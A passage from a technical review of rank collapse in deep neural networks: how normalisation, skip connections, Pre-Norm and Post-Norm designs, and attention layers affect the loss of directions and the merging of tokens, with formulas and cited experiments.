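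Chang and Lin also trained networks whose weights had to remain orthogonal throughout training. They built each weight matrix from Householder reflections, which have the form

I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖².

A reflection preserves all lengths whatever its vector v is, and so does a product of reflections. Training can therefore change the vectors without making the weights stretch one direction more than another. Networks with 500 layers trained successfully under this constraint. The result shows that preventing the weights from becoming uneven is enough to avoid failure, but not that correlation is the harmful part, because the constraint also stops large steps from making the weights grow.

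ReLU networks can also fail when every unit in some layer outputs zero for all inputs, because no gradient passes that layer and the network can fit only a constant. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) showed that deep, narrow ReLU networks often converge to the mean or the median of the target, the constants that minimize squared and absolute error respectively. Random weights practically never switch off a whole layer of 500 units, since the probability for one input is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, but large updates could do so during training. Such a layer has no variance, so R is undefined and this failure would not appear as an R close to 1.

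### Raising and lowering the rank before training

We can test more directly whether collapse causes training to fail or is only a symptom by changing the degree of collapse before training and seeing how learning changes. Daneshmand and colleagues did this in 2020, both increasing and reducing collapse.

In one experiment, researchers raised the rank by briefly training a plain network on an objective that did not use the labels. They passed a small batch of inputs through the network, computed 1/R without subtracting the means, and took a few gradient steps to increase it. After repeating this on several batches, they trained the network normally with SGD.

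On Fashion-MNIST, the plain 32-layer networks that could not learn from standard weights did learn after this preparation, and they learned better with 75 preparatory steps per layer than with 25. On CIFAR-10, preparation greatly reduced the slowdown that comes with depth, and deep plain networks then lowered their training loss faster than networks with batch normalisation. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the prepared networks seemed to overfit at 30 hidden layers, so the faster training may not lead to better results on new data.

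The preparatory steps may have improved the scale of the weights as well as the rank. These networks started from PyTorch's default weights, which shrink the average squared signal by a factor of 6 per layer, or about 10²⁵ over 32 layers. Multiplying all activations by the same number does not change the rank measure, so in a ReLU network without biases, the measure's gradient is perpendicular to each layer's weights. A step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it, and longer weights would counteract the shrinking signal.

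Because the measure doesn't subtract the means, increasing it also moves the representations of different inputs apart. The improvement in learning is evidence that collapse is harmful, but it doesn't show whether correlated units or merged inputs caused the harm.

To lower the rank, Daneshmand and colleagues changed the initial weights of networks with batch normalisation. They shifted the standard weights, which are uniform between −1/√N and 1/√N, to between 0 and 2/√N. This kept the variance the same but raised the mean from 0 to 1/√N. Fully connected networks then learned much more slowly, and VGG19 and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, could no longer fit CIFAR-10.

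A short calculation for a linear layer shows how strongly this change correlates the units. Every unit now adds up the same quantity, the sum of the incoming activations divided by √N, plus its own random combination. If the incoming activations are uncorrelated and each has variance v, the shared part has variance v and the unit's own part has variance v/3. The correlation between two units is therefore about

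v / (v + v/3) = 0.75.

In the next layer, the shared part sums activations that are already correlated, so at width 128 its variance is about 96 times that of one incoming unit. The correlation between units exceeds 0.99 after two layers. Batch normalisation doesn't change this correlation, because it rescales each unit separately. The theorem that batch normalisation preserves rank doesn't apply to these weights, because it requires them to be distributed symmetrically around zero.

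This is better evidence than the rescue of plain networks. Batch normalisation keeps signals at a normal size under either set of weights, so vanishing signals are unlikely to explain the difference. In both experiments, networks that started with a higher rank tended to keep a higher rank during training.

### Predicting accuracy from the angle between inputs

In a 2023 study, Jakub and Nica tested how well one form of collapse at the start, the merging of inputs, predicts accuracy across many architectures. They used their finite-width law to predict, from the layer widths alone, the angle between two initially orthogonal inputs at the last layer of an untrained ReLU network. They then trained 45 architectures on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, ten times each. The networks had 2 to 50 hidden layers of 10 to 200 units.

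On all three datasets, networks with a smaller predicted angle tended to be less accurate on test images. On MNIST, average accuracy ranged from 24% to 96% across architectures. Jakub and Nica propose using the prediction, which takes little compute, to discard unpromising architectures before training them. The infinite-width rule is less useful for this because it gives all networks of the same depth the same angle.

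Each network trained for only a single pass through the data (600 updates on MNIST and 500 on CIFAR-10). No architecture averaged more than 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the results compare how quickly the networks start to learn and are weak evidence of the accuracy they would eventually reach. After 500 updates, a collapsed network that learns slowly looks the same as one that never learns.

All the networks also used Adam with its default learning rate of 0.001, ten times the highest rate Chang and Lin tested with Adam on networks with 25 or more layers. Some of the deepest networks may have failed because the steps were too large, and a smaller rate might have narrowed the gap.

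The effect of the predicted angle on training is also hard to separate from other effects of depth and width. The angle depends partly on the sum of 1/N over the layers, where N is the layer width, and the same sum determines how much the size of signals and gradients varies between random networks. Under Hanin and Nica's formula, the typical squared signal length in a ReLU network with 50 layers of 50 units is about 8% of its average. A narrow, deep network is therefore likely to start with both collapsed representations and badly scaled signals, and either could lower its accuracy.

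## What skip connections and normalisation change

The calculations so far cover plain networks, which contain only weights and activation functions. Most deep networks in use also have skip connections and normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Designers introduced both to keep signals and gradients at a workable size, but they also affect how fast hidden units become correlated.

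### Batch normalisation

Over a batch of inputs, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each unit's weighted sum and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose a layer's activations lie almost on one line, and the part off the line is 1% as large as the part along it. Each unit in the next layer combines the two parts with random coefficients. The part along the line still dominates in most units, but in a layer of 500 units with normally distributed weights, about four units give that part a coefficient within 0.01 of zero. Their sums are tiny and contain roughly as much of the part off the line as of the part along it. Batch normalisation enlarges these sums to the same size as the others. Averaged over the layer, the share of the variance from the part off the line rises from 0.01% to about 1% in one layer.

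In 2020 Daneshmand and colleagues proved that this effect prevents collapse in linear networks of any depth. Each layer in their theorem computes

x′ = BN(x + γWx),

where BN is batch normalisation without the subtraction of the mean and γ sets the strength of the random part. Let the λₖ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products between units. Normalisation gives every unit an average square of 1, so the eigenvalues sum to N, and the effective number of units, computed without subtracting means, is N²/Σλₖ². The theorem puts its average over the layers at

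√((1 − a)N) or more, for a constant a below 1.

The proof tracks Σλₖ² from one layer to the next. After many layers this sum stops changing on average. To lowest order in γ, each layer adds 2γ²N² to it and subtracts 2γ²Σλₖ² and at least 8γ²(1 − a)Σλₖ³. These changes balance only if Σλₖ³ is at most N²/(1 − a) on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σλₖ²)² is at most Σλₖ · Σλₖ³, so Σλₖ² is at most about N^{3/2}/√(1 − a), which gives the bound.

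The theorem requires inputs that span all N directions, a small γ, and independent, bounded weights distributed symmetrically around zero. It also assumes that the distribution of activations settles into a unique steady state. The proof doesn't rule out that a approaches 1 as the width grows, but in the 2020 simulations a stayed below 0.9 at widths above 10. With a = 0.9, the theorem guarantees about 7 effective units in a layer of 500. In simulations of networks a million layers deep, the number of substantial directions grew roughly like √N, with or without skip connections. For 500 units, √N is about 22, so batch normalisation prevents total collapse but preserves only a small fraction of the width.

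Batch normalisation also keeps the representations of different inputs from becoming highly correlated. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved that in linear networks with batch normalisation, the activations of different inputs in a batch become nearly orthogonal. The deviation from orthogonality shrinks exponentially with depth, down to a floor proportional to the batch size divided by √N, where N is the layer width. Their proof assumes that the activations stay linearly independent. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a wide ReLU network with batch normalisation, the cosine between two inputs settles near 1/π for large batches. A single ReLU layer without normalisation gives orthogonal inputs the same cosine, but further layers without it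 push the cosine towards 1. Batch normalisation removes the offset that the inputs share before each ReLU, so the offset can't accumulate.

### Exploding gradients and their remedies

A layer that amplifies small differences between inputs also has large derivatives. Yang and colleagues proved that in wide, fully connected networks, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially towards the first layer for every activation function, provided that the similarities between inputs settle into the usual symmetric pattern. With ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, so it grows by a factor of about 200 million over 50 layers. Smaller batches make the growth faster. Changing the weight variance doesn't affect the growth, because normalisation cancels the change.

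A linear activation function minimises gradient growth. With one, gradients grow by a factor of (B − 2)/(B − 3) per layer for a batch of B inputs, or 1.008 for 128 inputs. Making the activation function more nearly linear therefore reduces the growth, and so does increasing the small constant that normalisation adds to avoid division by zero. Yang and colleagues also found in 2019 that a single step of gradient descent evens out the gradients across layers, unless they are so large that the arithmetic fails. This may be why moderately deep networks train despite the growth.

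Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, removed the unlimited growth of gradients with depth when the activations are linear, the weights are random and orthogonal, and the batch has as many inputs as each layer has units. If the inputs are linearly independent, their activations become exactly orthogonal in the limit of infinite depth, and the expected logarithm of the gradient's size stays below a constant times N⁵ at any depth, where N is the number of units per layer. For 100 units that bound is of order 10¹⁰, so it doesn't guarantee gradients of a practical size. In their experiments, gradients stayed bounded for ordinary batches but exploded when a batch contained the same image twice. Combining orthogonal weights with reshaped activation functions also prevented the explosion for some nonlinear networks.

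### Skip connections without normalisation

A skip connection with no normalisation slows collapse but doesn't stop it. Daneshmand and colleagues studied linear networks whose blocks compute x′ = x + γWx, with the same γ between 0 and 1 at every depth. They proved that if the weights are normally distributed, the activation matrix divided by its overall size converges to rank one as depth increases. For uniformly distributed weights, they proved this convergence only along some sequence of increasing depths.

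The earlier calculation for plain linear networks can be repeated to find the speed. Let a block compute x′ = x + βWx, where W has normal entries of variance 1/N and β is small. To order β², the ratio of averages gives

R′ − R ≈ (2β²/N)(1 − R)(1 + 2R).

The plain network follows nearly the same equation without the factor 2β², so a block with β = 0.1 changes R about one fiftieth as much as a plain layer does. At width 500, R reaches ½ after about 230 plain layers or about 11,600 such blocks.

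If β varies from block to block, the sum of β² over the blocks takes the place of depth. While R is small,

R ≈ (1 + 2Σβ²)/N.

If β is fixed, the sum grows without limit and R tends to 1, as the theorem requires. If β = 1/√L, the sum is 1 at any depth and R stays near 3/N. Daneshmand and colleagues noted that skip connections avoid collapse only if the branch shrinks with the total depth, and gave 1/L as an example. By this estimate, 1/√L is enough, though it shrinks more slowly.

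### Short and long paths through a residual network

*Transforming Rank* extends this analysis to the feedforward block of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The block computes

h′ = h + β W₂ φ(W₁ Norm(h)).

The residual stream is the vector h that passes from block to block, and the branch is the term that the block adds to h. The first matrix, W₁, usually maps h to about four times as many units, and W₂ maps the result back. Norm divides each input's vector by its root mean square, so the mean square of its entries is 1.

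The derivative of one block is I + βJ, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and J is the derivative of the branch. The branch-to-skip ratio r is the size of βJ divided by the size of I, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the branch has M weight matrices, each with α times the standard initial scale. If the stream's entries have an average square of 1, then

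r = √p · βα^M,

where p is the average squared slope of the activation function, ½ for ReLU. Since ReLU passes any positive factor through unchanged, networks with the same βα^M and otherwise identical random draws compute the same function at initialisation. Raising β and lowering α to match makes no difference.

For two blocks, the input-output Jacobian is

(I + βJ₂)(I + βJ₁) = I + βJ₁ + βJ₂ + β²J₂J₁.

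Each term in the expansion of a residual network is a path that takes either the skip or the branch at each block. A network with 48 blocks has one path that takes no branch, 48 that take one and 17,296 that take three. The path with no branch is the identity and has full rank. A path through many branches is a product of many random matrices, so it loses directions as a plain deep network does.

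Skip connections preserve rank by carrying part of the gradient around the operations that destroy rank. The paper shows this in a network with a skip connection around only every fourth block, where the effective rank falls from block to block and jumps back up at each skip.

The number of paths through k branches is about L^k/k!. Branches of different blocks have independent weights, so the paths point in nearly unrelated directions and add like steps of a random walk. If the ratio is the same in every block, the combined size of the paths through k branches, relative to the identity, is therefore about

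(βα^M√L)^k / √(k!),

apart from a constant factor for each branch. Depth, branch scale and weight scale enter only through βα^M√L. The measurements agree. To keep the effective rank fixed as L grew, βα^M had to fall in proportion to L^{−0.50}.

The size of βα^M also determines which paths dominate. In a 48-block network with β = 1, the paths through three branches had the largest combined size. With β = 1/√48, the path that uses only skip connections had the largest size.

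The assumption that branches are unrelated holds less well after training. In the language model GPT-2, the derivatives of different blocks were uncorrelated at initialisation, but after training their average cosine was 0.15 to 0.18, and their sum was about twice as large as it would be in a random walk.

### Normalising before the branch or after the addition

The original Transformer normalised the stream after each addition, which is called Post-Norm. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input to the branch, as in the formula above. At initialisation, the effective rank collapses in a deep Post-Norm network but levels off in a Pre-Norm network.

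The cause is the size of the stream. Under Pre-Norm nothing rescales it, so each block adds a vector of roughly fixed length in a nearly perpendicular direction, and the stream's length grows like √ℓ. The branch divides its input by that growing length, which makes its derivative correspondingly small. For ReLU with βα^M = 1, the ratio at block ℓ is

r = 1/√(ℓ + 1).

Post-Norm resets the stream to its original size at every block, so the ratio stays at 0.71. A ReLU network with no normalisation also keeps a constant ratio, because the derivative of its branch doesn't depend on the size of the branch's input. *Transforming Rank* found that rank falls at the same rate in both kinds of network.

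The table shows the combined size of all paths through exactly one branch, relative to the identity. This is the square root of the sum of r² over the blocks.

| Blocks | Post-Norm or no normalisation | Pre-Norm | Post-Norm with β = 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 48 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 384 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 2.5 | 0.7 |

At 384 blocks the paper measured 14 and 2.4.

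These sums explain how the theorem on skip connections can hold for networks that still train. The theorem assumes a fixed ratio, as in Post-Norm, so the sum of r² grows in proportion to depth. Under Pre-Norm the ratio decays and the sum grows only like ln L. For a network of width 256 with 384 blocks, putting r² in place of β² in the formula for R gives a rough estimate of about 20 effective directions under Pre-Norm and about one under Post-Norm. Pre-Norm doesn't prevent collapse at infinite depth, because ln L has no upper limit, but by the same estimate R would reach ½ only after about 10²⁶ blocks.

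Another possible explanation is that the normalisation itself causes the collapse. Dividing a vector by its length makes the result insensitive to changes along the vector, so every Post-Norm layer removes one direction from the gradient. The paper tested this by treating the length as a constant when computing derivatives, which keeps that direction in the gradient and leaves the forward pass unchanged. The rank still collapsed, and it never differed between the two versions by more than 0.4% of the full rank.

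Batch normalisation also comes after the addition in Daneshmand and colleagues' theorem, yet it preserves directions. Post-Norm multiplies all of one input's activations by a single number, which changes only the vector's length, whereas batch normalisation multiplies each unit by its own number, so it can strengthen the units that hold the weak directions.

### Which networks trained on CIFAR-10

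*Transforming Rank* trained networks of width 256 on CIFAR-10 with 12 to 384 blocks and several weight scales, and kept the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates. Pre-Norm networks kept an effective rank above 20% of the width and trained at every depth and scale. When the initial effective rank of Post-Norm networks was only 1–2% of the width, their accuracy dropped towards the 10% expected from guessing. A milder loss of rank lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

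At the standard weight scale, the highest learning rate at which Post-Norm networks trained fell from about 0.003 with 12 blocks to 0.0001 with 96. The best accuracy was 18% with 192 blocks and chance level with 384. Halving the weight scale, which divides the ratio by four in a two-matrix branch, let even the 384-block network reach at least 50% accuracy, though only at a learning rate of 0.00003.

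As with Chang and Lin's experiments on MNIST, the results don't separate the harm done by lost directions from that done by uneven stretching, which also requires smaller steps. Shallow networks of this kind already reach the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the grid shows which networks can train but not whether extra depth helps.

### The mean spike

Skip connections worsen another kind of collapse in the stream's activations. If the branch has only one weight matrix, followed by ReLU, the block adds the ReLU outputs directly to the stream. These outputs are never negative, so every block adds a positive average amount to every unit. The stream accumulates an offset along the direction in which all units are equal, which the paper calls a mean spike.

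The correlation between the mean outputs of two blocks follows from a short calculation. Once the offset dominates, every input reaches the next block as nearly the same vector. Each unit's weighted sum is then a standard normal number that depends only on that block's weights. Different blocks have independent weights, so the average product of their outputs is the squared mean of a ReLU output, 1/(2π). The average square of a ReLU output is ½. The cosine between the two blocks' mean outputs is therefore

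(1/(2π)) / ½ = 1/π ≈ 0.318.

The measured average over all pairs of blocks was 0.320. The shared part grows in proportion to the number of blocks, while the unrelated parts grow only as its square root. After 512 blocks of width 256, one direction accounted for nearly all of the squared activation, and the effective rank was about 2.

A second matrix after the ReLU prevents the collapse by sending each block's offset in a different random direction. The mean outputs of different blocks were then uncorrelated, and the effective rank stayed near half the width. An activation function with mean zero, such as tanh, creates no offset. Subtracting the average over units before the branch only slows the collapse, because the ReLU then creates a new offset, but subtracting the average from the branch's output works.

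The two-matrix design also helps the branch's own derivative keep full rank. ReLU switches off about half of the units between the matrices, so the first matrix must at least double the width for the remaining units to span the whole stream. The usual fourfold expansion leaves about twice as many active units as needed.

The spike harms training less than its effective rank suggests. Without normalisation, networks with one matrix per block failed at about 50 blocks and those with two at about 100. The stream grew by a factor of 10⁰·¹⁷ per block in the one-matrix networks and 10⁰·⁰⁸⁷ in the two-matrix networks, so both kinds failed when their signals had grown by a factor of roughly 10⁸·⁵. This growth is enough to explain the failures without considering rank. With normalised branch inputs, the two designs reached CIFAR-10 accuracies within a point of each other at every depth up to 1,000,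 although one started with an effective rank near 2. That low rank mostly reflects the offset that all inputs share, which training may be able to cancel.

### Late layers that contribute little

Under Pre-Norm, the decaying ratio preserves rank by bringing deep blocks close to the identity, since a block that barely changes its input can't lose directions. For random weights with βα^M = 1, the ratio at block 99 is 0.1. When short paths dominate, the network behaves like an average of many shallow networks, and there is little pressure on its layers to build on one another.

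Trained language models show this pattern, which Sun and colleagues named the "curse of depth" in 2025. According to *Transforming Rank*, they found that removing single deep layers from Pre-Norm models causes little loss of performance, and that the derivatives of those blocks approach the identity. In GPT-2, the stream grows faster with depth after training than at initialisation, mostly in the last blocks, which shrinks the ratio further.

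*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) intervened on individual layers and found that the second half of a model's layers doesn't build further on the results of earlier ones. The models also didn't use more of their depth on more complex inputs. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions for the Qwen-2.5 models, which have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models had more effective layers, but the share of effective layers stayed about the same. Versions trained for long written reasoning used no more of their depth than the base models. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, found that protein models also depend mostly on a subset of their layers.

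In these comparisons, many other things vary along with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) changed only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and still found that layers in deeper models were less useful and more interchangeable.

The late layers do contribute. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. This is expected if most layers make similar small corrections, because averaging L independent noisy estimates reduces their squared error by a factor of L. The loss should fall faster if layers build on one another, and some tasks seem to need layers that do. According to work that *Transforming Rank* cites, deeper Transformers beat shallower, wider ones of equal or larger size on synthetic problems with several reasoning steps.

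The shrinking ratio is probably only part of the cause. At initialisation it depends on a block's absolute position, so block 30 should be equally effective in a 32-layer model and a 64-layer one. But Hu and colleagues found that the number of effective layers grows with model size. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also found that layers at the same relative position correspond best between models of different depth, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. This suggests that training also contributes.

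Trained networks can also partly offset the growth of the residual stream by producing larger outputs in late layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that after L independent additions of length 1, a layer needs an output of length about √L to overwrite the stream. It attributes these larger outputs to the learned scaling factors in the late layers' normalisation.

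As a remedy, Sun and colleagues multiply the normalised input of block ℓ by 1/√ℓ. *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, uses this multiplier to rebalance the contributions of early and late layers. In random ReLU blocks, however, it shrinks the branch by a larger factor than the stream. At block 100 it lowers the nominal ratio of βα^M to the stream's scale from 0.14 to about 0.05, so any benefit must come from training.

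*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several such methods in models with up to 512 layers, tuning the learning rate for each:

| Method | Effect of adding layers |
|---|---|
| Post-Norm | Training diverges from 192 layers |
| Sun and colleagues' scaling | Loss gets worse beyond 96 layers |
| Pre-Norm | No gain after 256 layers, worse at 512 |
| DeepNet | Loss improves at every depth tested |

DeepNet, a form of Post-Norm, enlarges the skip and shrinks the initial branch, which lowers the branch-to-skip ratio. Its success and the failure of ordinary Post-Norm both fit the rank-based account. Ordinary Post-Norm broke down at about the same depth as on CIFAR-10. LayerRoPE, which widens the stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth.

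*Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large language model, shrinks the branch by starting the scaling factors of its normalisation layers in proportion to 1/L to keep training stable. This preserves nearly all directions at the start, but it makes every block almost the identity. Many of the largest models keep β = 1, which suggests that a stronger branch has practical benefits.

Other approaches try to make late layers useful without removing the skip connection. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that gain layers during training. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models reached their final performance only at the last layer, and the better of the two growth methods matched or exceeded conventional training on reasoning tests.

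Hyper-connections and attention residuals replace plain addition with more flexible ways of combining the outputs of earlier layers. In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) describe a constrained form of hyper-connections as an expanded residual stream, and report that both this form and attention residuals improve language modelling at scale. *DepthBench* (2026) found that different layers keep doing different things with these connections, whereas the representations of deep layers grew increasingly similar in the other architectures it tested.

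## Attention layers and the merging of tokens

The layers described so far process each input separately. Attention layers, the other main part of a Transformer, combine information from different places in a text. The text is a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of activations. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a weight matrix. Stacking many of these layers can make all the tokens' vectors the same.

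### Repeated averaging

In an example with three tokens of one unit each, the values are 0, 4 and 8. Each token gives weight ½ to itself and ¼ to each of the others, so the averaging matrix A has the rows (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼) and (¼, ¼, ½). One layer turns the values into 3, 4 and 5, and a second turns them into 3.75, 4 and 4.25, so each layer divides the differences by four. With T tokens and no weight smaller than m, one layer multiplies the gap between the largest and the smallest value by at most 1 − Tm. Here T is 3 and m is ¼, so the bound is ¼, which matches the shrinkage above exactly. The weight matrix that follows is the same for every token, so identical tokens stay identical.

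When tokens merge, the rows of the activation matrix become alike, as they do when inputs merge, but here the rows are the tokens of one text. Attention layers mix these tokens, whereas separate inputs don't affect each other. If all the tokens merge, every position in a text has the same vector. Two texts can still have different vectors, but the vectors no longer distinguish one position in a text from another.

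Graph neural networks average in a similar way. Their inputs are linked nodes, such as papers that cite one another, and each layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours before applying weights. With depth, nodes can merge, which is called over-smoothing, and feature channels (the columns of the activation matrix) can become correlated, which is called over-correlation. Without activation functions, both follow from the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix, which is the same at every layer. In a connected graph, the largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all nodes are equal. If the next two are 0.9 and 0.8, then after 20 layers differences between nodes along the second pattern have shrunk to 12% of their original size, and those along the third to 1%. The second pattern now holds about 99% of their combined variance, if the two started out equal. Every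 channel is then nearly a constant plus a multiple of the second pattern, so any two channels have a correlation close to 1 or −1. Enlarging the remaining differences would undo the over-smoothing but not the over-correlation.

### Why attention loses rank so quickly

In a graph network of this kind, the links fix the averaging weights. An attention layer computes them from the tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by two weight matrices to get a query and a key, each with d entries. The score aₜₛ is the inner product of token t's query and token s's key, divided by √d. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

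Aₜₛ = e^{aₜₛ} / Σᵤ e^{aₜᵤ}.

A third matrix, the value matrix, multiplies the average. Most models compute several such averages in parallel, called heads.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a network made only of attention layers loses rank doubly exponentially with depth. The reason is that similar tokens also produce similar averaging weights. Write each token's vector as x̄ + rₜ, where x̄ is the part that all tokens share, and let M combine the query and key matrices. Up to the factor 1/√d, the score is

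x̄ᵀMx̄ + rₜᵀMx̄ + x̄ᵀMrₛ + rₜᵀMrₛ.

The first two terms are the same for every s, so they cancel in the softmax. The third is the same for every t, so it gives all tokens the same weights. Only the last term makes the weights of two tokens differ, and it is quadratic in r. The difference between two tokens' outputs is the difference in their weights times the vectors rₛ, so it is cubic in r.

If the constant multiplying the cube is 1, differences of size 0.1 become 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. A fixed matrix that divided differences by four at each layer would leave them at 0.0016 after three. The theorem covers both trained and random weights. It guarantees collapse if the tokens start close enough together and 4βH is below √d, where H is the number of heads and β bounds the size of the weights. Dong and colleagues call this condition pessimistic because they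 saw collapse even when it was far from being met.

In a 2021 experiment, tokens merged rapidly in three Transformer language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, when their skip connections were removed. This happened in both the untrained and trained versions, tested on 32 excerpts of Wikipedia biographies. The result for the trained models is weak evidence, because without skips the feedforward blocks receive inputs unlike any they were trained on.

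Dong and colleagues trained complete Transformers on three small tasks: memorising random labels, sorting letters, and finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They kept only the paths that pass through a given number of attention layers. Paths through one layer reached accuracies above 80% for memorising, 60% for sorting and 65% for finding boundary points, while long paths did little better than guessing. Short paths also dominate in residual networks without attention.

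### Gradients of the query and key weights

Once all tokens have the same vector, any weighted average of them is that same vector, so the attention weights don't affect the output. The gradients of the query and key matrices are therefore zero, and the network can't learn where to direct attention. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) proves this under the assumption that attention starts out uniform, with every weight equal to 1/T for T tokens.

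They also calculated the gradients for tokens that are only partly alike. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the squared gradient of the query weights is proportional to (1 − ρ)² and that of the value weights to 1 + ρ(T − 1), where T is the number of tokens. Compared with uncorrelated tokens, 100 tokens at ρ = 0.9 make the first 1% as large and the second about 90 times as large. No single learning rate suits both, which may be one reason Transformers usually train better with Adam's separate step sizes than with SGD.

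Skip connections slow the merging without stopping it. For linear units, uniform attention and orthogonal tokens of equal length, the equations of Noci and colleagues reduce to

ρ = (g − 1) / (T − 1 + g), with g = (1 + α²)^L,

where α scales the attention branch. The skip carries the differences between tokens through unchanged, while every layer enlarges the part they share. With 128 tokens and α = 1, ρ reaches 0.5 after seven layers and 0.97 after twelve. With α = 1/√L, g never exceeds e and ρ stays below 0.014 at any depth. The same scaling keeps hidden units from becoming correlated in linear residual networks.

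A 2022 experiment tested the remedy on German-to-English translation, using models with six encoder and six decoder blocks. Trained with SGD, the standard Post-Norm model scored 31.4 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Scaling the residual branches by 1/√L and removing normalisation raised the score to 32.8. Also multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which enlarges the query and key gradients, raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of the Post-Norm model trained with Adam.

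*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) found that dropout also prevents complete merging at initialisation, with the correlation between tokens settling below 1. This agrees with the result for fully connected networks, where dropout removes the fixed point at a cosine of 1. However, part of the remaining difference between tokens is random noise from dropout, which carries no information about the text.

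### Collapse that grows with the length of the text

A single attention layer can push its outputs toward a single direction when the text is long. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) studied a layer with random weights and orthogonal input tokens. As the number of tokens T grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix approaches 1, while the second largest shrinks like 1/√T. The largest corresponds to a plain average over all tokens. They proved that the stable rank of the matrix of inner products between the tokens' outputs therefore approaches 1.

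Attention merges tokens only partially if each attention weight is about 1/T times a random factor with mean 1 and variance σ², where T is the number of tokens. This merging has been described as convergence to a single point, but the cosine between the outputs of two tokens is only about 1/(1 + σ²), however long the text is. If the attention scores have variance 1, the cosine is 0.37, and 63% of the squared activation lies outside the dominant direction. The stable rank doesn't reflect this because it squares the eigenvalues of the inner-product matrix, which makes thousands of weak directions negligible.

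Longer sequences do merge tokens that already share a component, because averaging over more tokens cancels their individual parts and leaves the shared part. With the same scores and an initial cosine of 0.1, one layer raises the cosine to about 0.55 for 10 tokens and 0.985 for 1,000. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that the stable rank fell with length in untrained BERT-type models on real sentences, whose tokens aren't orthogonal.

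Their remedy is to subtract 1/T from every averaging weight, which removes the mean token from the output. The stable rank after one layer then grows in proportion to T. Collapse with depth slows but doesn't stop. It occurred even when they replaced the averaging matrix with the identity, so that tokens exchanged no information. The product of random value matrices still stretches the activations towards one direction, as it does in a linear network. They also note that if attention is exactly uniform, subtracting 1/T makes every weight zero.

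### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Larger query and key weights make attention less uniform, but they cause a different failure. In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated where the transition between the two failures occurs in the limit of very long texts. They set the variance of the attention scores to β² ln T, where T is the text length and β measures the scale of the query and key weights.

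The critical value β = √2 comes from counting the scores that contribute most to the softmax total. For normally distributed scores, most of the total should come from scores near β² ln T, and a text with T tokens has about T^{1 − β²/2} of these. If β is below √2, their number grows with T, so many tokens share the weight and the layer outputs nearly the same average for every token, which is called rank collapse. If β is above √2, the expected number of such scores is below one, and the few largest scores take most of the weight. This is called entropy collapse because the averaging weights have low entropy. At β = 1.8, the squared weights in a row sum to 1 − √2/1.8 = 0.21 regardless of the text's length, as if about five tokens shared all the weight equally.

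The threshold is √2 for orthogonal tokens of normalised length, and it rises as tokens become more alike. In texts of realistic length the transition is gradual, and its effects begin at about half the threshold.

Entropy collapse keeps tokens distinct, but the random initial weights determine which tokens receive attention, and training becomes unstable. Skip connections can correct rank collapse but not entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend combining small query and key weights with strong skip connections. The skip strength needed increases with depth.

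A stronger skip connection slows the merging of tokens. When attention is nearly uniform, each layer multiplies the ratio between the shared part of the tokens and their differences by 1 + σ_v²/α², where α is now the factor on the skip and σ_v² is the scale of the value weights. At σ_v² = 0.2, the setting in their main experiment, 60 layers multiply this ratio by about 56,000 if α = 1, by 170 if α = 1.5 and by 19 if α = 2. Feedforward blocks add some further merging.

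The theory was tested by training BERT-style models to fill in hidden words in TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. With 60 layers and the usual small query and key weights (β about 0.02), the models trained successfully at skip strengths α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed at the standard α = 1. At β = 1.8, models failed at all three skip strengths. Those models had only 12 layers, too few for rank collapse to explain the failure. The experiment used one pass through the data, one learning rate and six settings, so it supports the division into three regions but doesn't locate the boundaries precisely.

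Below the critical β, the query and key gradients vanish for long texts even if the tokens are distinct, which suggests that no initialisation works. But Giorlandino and Goldt explain that gradients still reach the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, through the skip connections. The calculation relies on a symmetry between tokens, which the first update then breaks.

In models that predict the next token, each token averages only over itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens have few tokens to average over and only later ones merge.

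### What exact rank leaves out

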